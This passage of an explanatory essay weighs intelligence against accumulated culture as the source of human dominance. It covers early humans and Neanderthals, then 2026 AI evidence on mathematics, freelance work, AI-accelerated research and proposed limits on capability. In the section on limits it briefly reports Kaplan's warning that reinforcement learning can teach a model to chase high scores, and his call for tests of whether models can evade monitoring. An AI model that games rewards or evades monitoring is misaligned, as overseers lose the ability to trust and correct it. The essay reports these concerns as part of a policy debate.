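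Among living and recent peoples, the main influence on toolkits seems to depend on how people get their food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* examined 40 small farming and herding groups. Differences in population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent of the variation in their total number of parts, while the risk of food running out had no significant effect. By contrast, *Tool use as adaptation* describes richer toolkits among North American hunter-gatherer groups that faced greater risk. This difference fits the entangled-cause view, which predicts that the leading cause will change with the circumstances.

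These comparisons show that people with the same brains can have very different amounts of technology. They don't measure the effect of intelligence, because there is no reason to think it differed between the groups.

### Large brains without dominance

Humans gained power over other animals long after their brains grew large, which suggests that a better brain was not enough. Early humans made stone handaxes for well over a million years with little change in design, although their brains grew considerably in that time. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts weren't obviously more complex than those of animals that lack cultural learning. Some birds' nests, for example, are very elaborate. Our own species had brains about as large as today's some 300,000 years ago but began farming less than 12,000 years ago, after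 about 96 percent of its history had passed.

The brain could still be the explanation if size is the wrong measure. Skulls suggest that the shape of the human brain kept changing until between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so its workings may have improved late. *The acheulean handaxe* raises a problem for this. Signs of modern behaviour appear at several African sites from 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, then vanish and return thousands of years later. If this behaviour came from an inherited improvement about 100,000 years ago, it is hard to see why people would lose it and get it back. They could easily lose a technique, as the Polar Inuit did.

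Conditions during the last ice age may also explain the delay before farming. In 2001 Richerson, Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that the climate was then too dry and unstable for agriculture, and that the air held too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. After the ice age ended, people in several parts of the world took up farming independently. This is a problem for the view that intelligence was enough by itself, but it gives little support to the view that culture was decisive. It suggests that people with our brains and a good deal of inherited knowledge take up farming fairly reliably once the climate allows it.

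Neanderthals are another test of whether intelligence explains human dominance. Their brains were at least as large as ours, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after our species had spread into Europe. Some researchers think that more of the Neanderthal brain was devoted to vision and less to social life. If so, intelligence could still explain the outcome, but the evidence for this difference comes mostly from the shape of skulls and eye sockets. Recent discoveries have made Neanderthals look more capable. In December 2025, archaeologists reported that people at Barnham in eastern England, probably early Neanderthals, were making fire about 400,000 years ago by striking pyrite against flint.

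There were also very few Neanderthals. A 2024 genetic estimate put their population at the equivalent of about 2,400 breeding individuals. In 2019 a team led by Krist Vaesen simulated groups of between 50 and 5,000 and found that inbreeding, trouble finding mates and random swings in births and deaths could have wiped them out within 10,000 years, even if they were as clever as us and never met us. They didn't vanish completely, since most people outside Africa have about 2 percent Neanderthal DNA. Our own species also didn't always win. *Homo sapiens* lived in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago, but later remains from the same region are Neanderthal, so if our brains gave us a decisive advantage, it took a long time to appear.

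Other explanations put the cause further back. Hunter-gatherers live in camps that include many unrelated people, who often move between camps. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue that this social life came first, and that the abilities to teach, copy and combine ideas evolved as adaptations to it. One hypothesis discussed in *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) is that the animals people hunted became smaller over hundreds of thousands of years. Smaller prey is harder to live on, which would have favoured better tools, better brains and closer cooperation together. If so, intelligence was partly an effect of the same change that made humans powerful.

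### Why culture also needs brains

The best reply in defence of intelligence is that only a clever animal can have a culture like ours. A child who copies an adult has to notice which actions matter and guess what the adult is trying to do. That is a way of modelling one's surroundings, so the advantage that Herrmann and colleagues measured is itself a kind of intelligence. Existing tools and techniques are separate from this ability, and counting them as intelligence too would repeat the difficulty with Sullivan's companies.

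The two accounts differ on whether people understand the techniques they use. If individual intelligence is the main reason for human dominance, some people should understand why a technique works and explain it to others. If culture is the main reason, people should often use good techniques without knowing why they work. Boyd and colleagues describe women in Fiji who avoid certain fish during pregnancy. The taboo protects them from poisons, but they give quite different reasons for it. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes the long processing that removes cyanide from bitter manioc. A clever cook who skipped some steps might notice nothing, because small amounts of cyanide have no taste and do their damage slowly.

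In 2019 Derex, Boyd and colleagues had chains of five people adjust weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. Each person saw the previous person's last two settings. The wheels got faster, but the last people understood them no better than the first. Children behave as if they expect methods to work for reasons they don't understand. When an adult opens a puzzle box and includes plainly useless steps, children copy them all, while chimpanzees mostly skip them and get the reward more efficiently.

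This is decent evidence against the view that individuals worked everything out for themselves, although a wheel with four weights is much simpler than a Moon rocket. The rocket's engineers needed a great deal of causal understanding, but they had learned most of it from other people. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, a 2025 study of the last 3.3 million years, also treats learning as a mixture of working things out and learning from others. It argues that trial and error works best within arrangements such as apprenticeship.

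Yudkowsky considers a possible problem with extrapolating from apes and humans to something more intelligent. Our ancestors may have crossed a threshold when they became able to accumulate knowledge, and most of our power may come from that. Since a threshold can only be crossed once, the next increase in intelligence might bring far less. He answers that humans may be barely past the threshold, since we can't copy a complete skill from one person to another. The printing press supports his answer, because it seems to have brought large gains long after people could speak and write. Comparing apes with humans can't settle the question, since the comparison covers only one crossing.

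### Brains without knowledge, knowledge without brains

The test for local dominance requires changing intelligence and knowledge separately. One hypothetical group would have our brains but no inherited knowledge, and another would have all our knowledge but less capable brains.

Lost explorers are only a rough guide to the first group, because they had plenty of knowledge, though not the kind they needed. In *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Henrich and McElreath describe Robert Burke's expedition, which set out in 1860 to cross Australia from south to north with food for twelve weeks. When the food ran out, Burke and his companions lived partly on nardoo, a fern that local people ate safely. They probably didn't prepare it properly, so it would have destroyed a vitamin they needed. Burke and William Wills died. John King went to live with the local people, who fed him until a rescue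 party came.

Deaf children in Nicaragua showed what people can create without being taught when survival isn't at stake. Until schools brought them together from the late 1970s, they had no shared language, and each had managed only a limited set of gestures at home. At school they began to invent a language, and younger children who joined them made it more systematic. Within a couple of decades, it had become a complete new sign language. So people can rebuild an important part of culture quickly, but these children had food, teachers and, most importantly, other deaf children to communicate with.

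For the second group, the nearest evidence comes from apes raised by people. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee, Viki, in their home and taught her to say about four words. Apes using signs or symbols have done much better, and Kanzi learned to make stone tools, but no ape has learned more than a small fraction of what was available to learn. But an ape's brain is an extreme case, and an extinct human species with a brain somewhat smaller than ours might have learned most of what a hunter needs.

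In a winter on King William Island, the hunters with smaller brains would be more likely to survive than the group with larger brains, provided they could remember how to make the clothes and find the seals. In a milder place where both groups could survive, the advantage might reverse after a few thousand generations, because the larger-brained group could discover new things while the hunters would struggle even to keep the knowledge they had. The larger-brained group would still need enough people in contact with one another to preserve its discoveries, and a climate in which it could farm.

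## What AI systems show so far

AI lets us come closer to isolating the effect of intelligence than early humans do. When a company replaces one model with a more capable one, its customers still have the same staff, equipment and laws the next day. Nobody can improve the brains of a band of hunters while keeping their tools, numbers and climate the same. AI systems also run on silicon, so their progress bears on the substrate claim as well as on local dominance.

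The test is only partial, because newer models usually also come with more computing power, more money, better software around them and more copies running at once. Their results may therefore not be due to intelligence alone.

### Where thinking is nearly the whole task

Mathematics comes closest to isolating intelligence. A proof needs no laboratory, customers or permits, and a computer can check it.

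Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard, unpublished math problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38 percent in early 2026. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, a score rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

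OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 percent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had never seen and 25 percent of those it had seen. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of cheating.

AI has also settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. One concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. If the table has a and b in its top row and c and d below them, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the permanent adds up a great many products, and the determinant subtracts half of those products instead of adding them. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so finding the determinant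 of a table with 60 rows and columns takes about 72,000 multiplications, while the best general method known for the permanent needs more than 10^19 steps.

Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of this, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

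OpenAI's researchers had been giving their models open problems for more than a year. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that groundbreaking results began when they upgraded to a model that was better at predicting text. The researchers posed problems the same way before and after the upgrade, so the better model is the obvious explanation, though more computing time per problem could also have helped.

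This is good evidence for local dominance within mathematics. But little besides ability varies there, so the claim also has to hold where other things vary.

### Freelance work, a laboratory and classrooms

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and the index measures how often people judge its work at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and three other models scored between 17.9 and 21.3 percent.

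Most of this sixteenfold rise probably comes from more capable models. Some of it may come from the software that agents use to edit drawings or video, or from extra computing power, since Fable's score comes from a "high effort" setting that uses more of it. The index leaves out finding a client, agreeing on a price and adapting when the client changes their mind, so someone using Fable would still have to do those things or find a way for it to do them.

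Laboratory work also requires manual skill. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could consult AI models, and the others had only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed a core set of tasks, with completion rates of about 5 percent with AI and 7 percent without.

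Because nearly everyone failed, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, when the best AI could solve only 5% of Tier 4, so we can't infer from it how much today's models would help. Still, a novice has to notice that something looks wrong and describe it before any model can solve the problem, and would need practice even with perfect advice.

Two trials of AI tutors had different results. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and it was more than a typical year's progress there. Stronger pupils gained most. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee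 that used Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and their gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it.

The teachers may have made the difference, but the trials also used different tutors, in countries where pupils start from different levels and have different alternatives. To find out what mattered, researchers would have to vary only the teacher's role among similar pupils with the same tutor, then vary only the tutor's model. The Tennessee result does show that making a more intelligent tutor available needn't change much, because its intelligence can matter only if pupils use it.

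### Why the economy has changed less

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, which makes increased demand for construction workers one of AI's clearest effects on employment so far.

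The layoff count could be too high or too low. Companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or they can shrink because of AI without layoffs, by not replacing people who leave. Employment figures can also miss productivity gains, since a firm that uses AI to produce twice as much with the same staff shows no change in employment. National productivity figures would include that gain, mixed with the effects of investment, demand and other changes firms made that year.

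The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganized the work. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish improving AI methods from building useful products and from changing how people and organizations work, and a sudden breakthrough in methods need not speed up the other two.

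They also argue that people worry too much about intelligence and too little about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Their evidence is human history, in which power grew enormously while biology barely changed. This argument applies the entangled-cause view to AI. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor had already called the connection between AI's capabilities and its social or economic effects "extremely weak", and named product development and adoption as the bottlenecks.

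The usual reply is that a more capable system removes bottlenecks that held back the last one. Early chatbots were of limited use to a company until programmers connected them to its files. An agent that can operate ordinary software does some of that connecting itself. More capable systems help most where the bottleneck is a shortage of skilled work, and less where the delay comes from regulators, customers who don't trust the product, or managers who would lose their jobs in a reorganization.

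Both sides can accept small effects on employment in 2026, so the job figures are weak evidence for either. They disagree about whether the delay before businesses put new models to serious use will shrink. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, businesses should take roughly as long to reorganize around the models of 2028 as around those of 2024. But if AI keeps removing its own bottlenecks, each generation should come into serious use faster than the last.

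### AI that speeds up AI research

That is most likely to happen at AI companies, because their staff understand the models, write software for a living and can use the latest version before it goes on sale.

METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

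METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores have since risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. METR also judges, more broadly, that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's researchers wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3.

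METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If that guess is right, Anthropic would have sped up to only about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is a large effect for a cause that hardly existed a few years ago. Some employees reported much more in informal Slack polls, estimating that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

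Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had made a similar point about code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa noted that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

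METR's estimate has several weaknesses:

- The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.
- Growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI finds that the best public models gained 14 points a year on its index once companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, against 6 for other models. Anthropic's first reasoning model appeared almost a year into METR's baseline period.
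- Different choices of analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).
- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

The best evidence for the view that AI removes bottlenecks is that METR saw no significant limit in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But METR's researchers changed their minds about the limits several times during the work, and they aren't confident in that conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI developing its successors without people)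 less than a year away. A year of acceleration can't establish how the rest of the curve will go, as Ord's analysis of growth in steps implies.

OpenAI's figures in *Research acceleration* suggest tighter limits. Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents complete on their own rises from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. Success also varies widely by the kind of task, with agents succeeding at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involve writing code for the systems that run finished models.

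Agents' working time at OpenAI has grown elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On the company's internal version of the index, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 percent faster than the 14 points on Epoch AI's version. The two versions may not match exactly, and much of the agents' work is too recent to have reached a finished model. But such a large increase in one input with so small an increase in output is what we would expect if some other input were scarce.

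One candidate is computing power for experiments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. But use of agents and available computing power both grew over the same period, so we can't tell from the record which mattered more.

OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its people. This is close to the comparison needed to test local dominance. Taken literally, the answers mean that the typical researcher values the agents highly but would rather lose them than half of their team's computing power. However, these are opinions about a situation nobody has tried, and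 teams short of computing power might value it especially highly.

### Skill without judgement

OpenAI's staff said that most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came from people, although one specialist credited an agent with important suggestions. Researchers also thought they were better than AI at choosing which directions to pursue.

Independent tests gave similar results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models and added more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

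For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents abandoned them based on poor or artificial data. The agents also left more than half their model budget unspent. Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach.

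In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that such problems make benchmarks a poor guide to real work. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that agents could handle with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. But OpenAI warns that its staff may give agents different tasks as the models improve. If people give better agents messier work, the success rate will understate the improvement.

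Not all of these failures are evidence for the entangled-cause view. An agent that can't tell a promising idea from a dead end is lacking in intelligence itself. AI has improved fastest at tasks with checkable answers, so weak results on other tasks may mean only that it isn't yet very intelligent there. Feedback from outside the model also helps explain the unevenness, though. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, needs a quick and reliable way to recognize success. Code and proofs provide one, but it may take years to learn whether a new research direction has succeeded.

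### Whether the builders could stop

Kurzweil thought that halting technological progress was essentially impossible. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI and are in a position to slow that progress, proposed doing so. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise over time, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

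OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. These pauses show that growth in AI depends on people's decisions, but they are far too short to show that it can be stopped. Vinge argued that anyone who holds back gets overtaken. OpenAI described the "real competitive cost" of its pause and said it didn't know whether its rivals followed comparable standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. An agreement to slow down together would be a way around this problem.

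Pachocki suggested basing any limit on perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. On the logarithmic version that OpenAI tracks, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the surprising mathematical results came at a score of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7 and proposes that developers agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor such systems better.

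Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing this measure. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
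| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing what people want. He preferred to combine capability tests, outside audits, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a delay before companies use a new model to build its successor.

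Pachocki had acknowledged the gap, so the two men disagree mainly about how useful the measure is. Kaplan's objection matters more to the inevitability claim than this dispute does. If developers can reach similar abilities by several routes, blocking one may only redirect growth, as Vinge expected. But every route needs more chips than most companies can afford, so a broader agreement might still hold.

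Nobody has made that agreement yet. If companies kept one for many years even though breaking it would have been profitable, that would be strong evidence against the claim that competition makes growth in intelligence unstoppable. A failed agreement would be weaker evidence for the claim, because a few companies competing in one century are a poor guide to complex systems in general.

### Not a second origin

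AI systems have produced mathematical proofs that no person had found, which strengthens the case that intelligence can grow past the limits of neurons. That growth still depends on people, who build the chips, choose most of the research and provide the money.

AI came from human intelligence rather than arising independently, so it isn't another case of convergence like the crow and the octopus. People designed the hardware and the training methods, and a language model begins by learning to predict an enormous collection of text, much of it human writing. Even the proof about permanents answered a question people had asked and used mathematical language they had developed over centuries.

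Some systems learn with much less human material. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero had learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. After three days it won by 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. So strong play doesn't have to come from copying people, at least in a game with fixed rules. But people still chose the game, programmed its rules, defined winning and designed the system's learning method.
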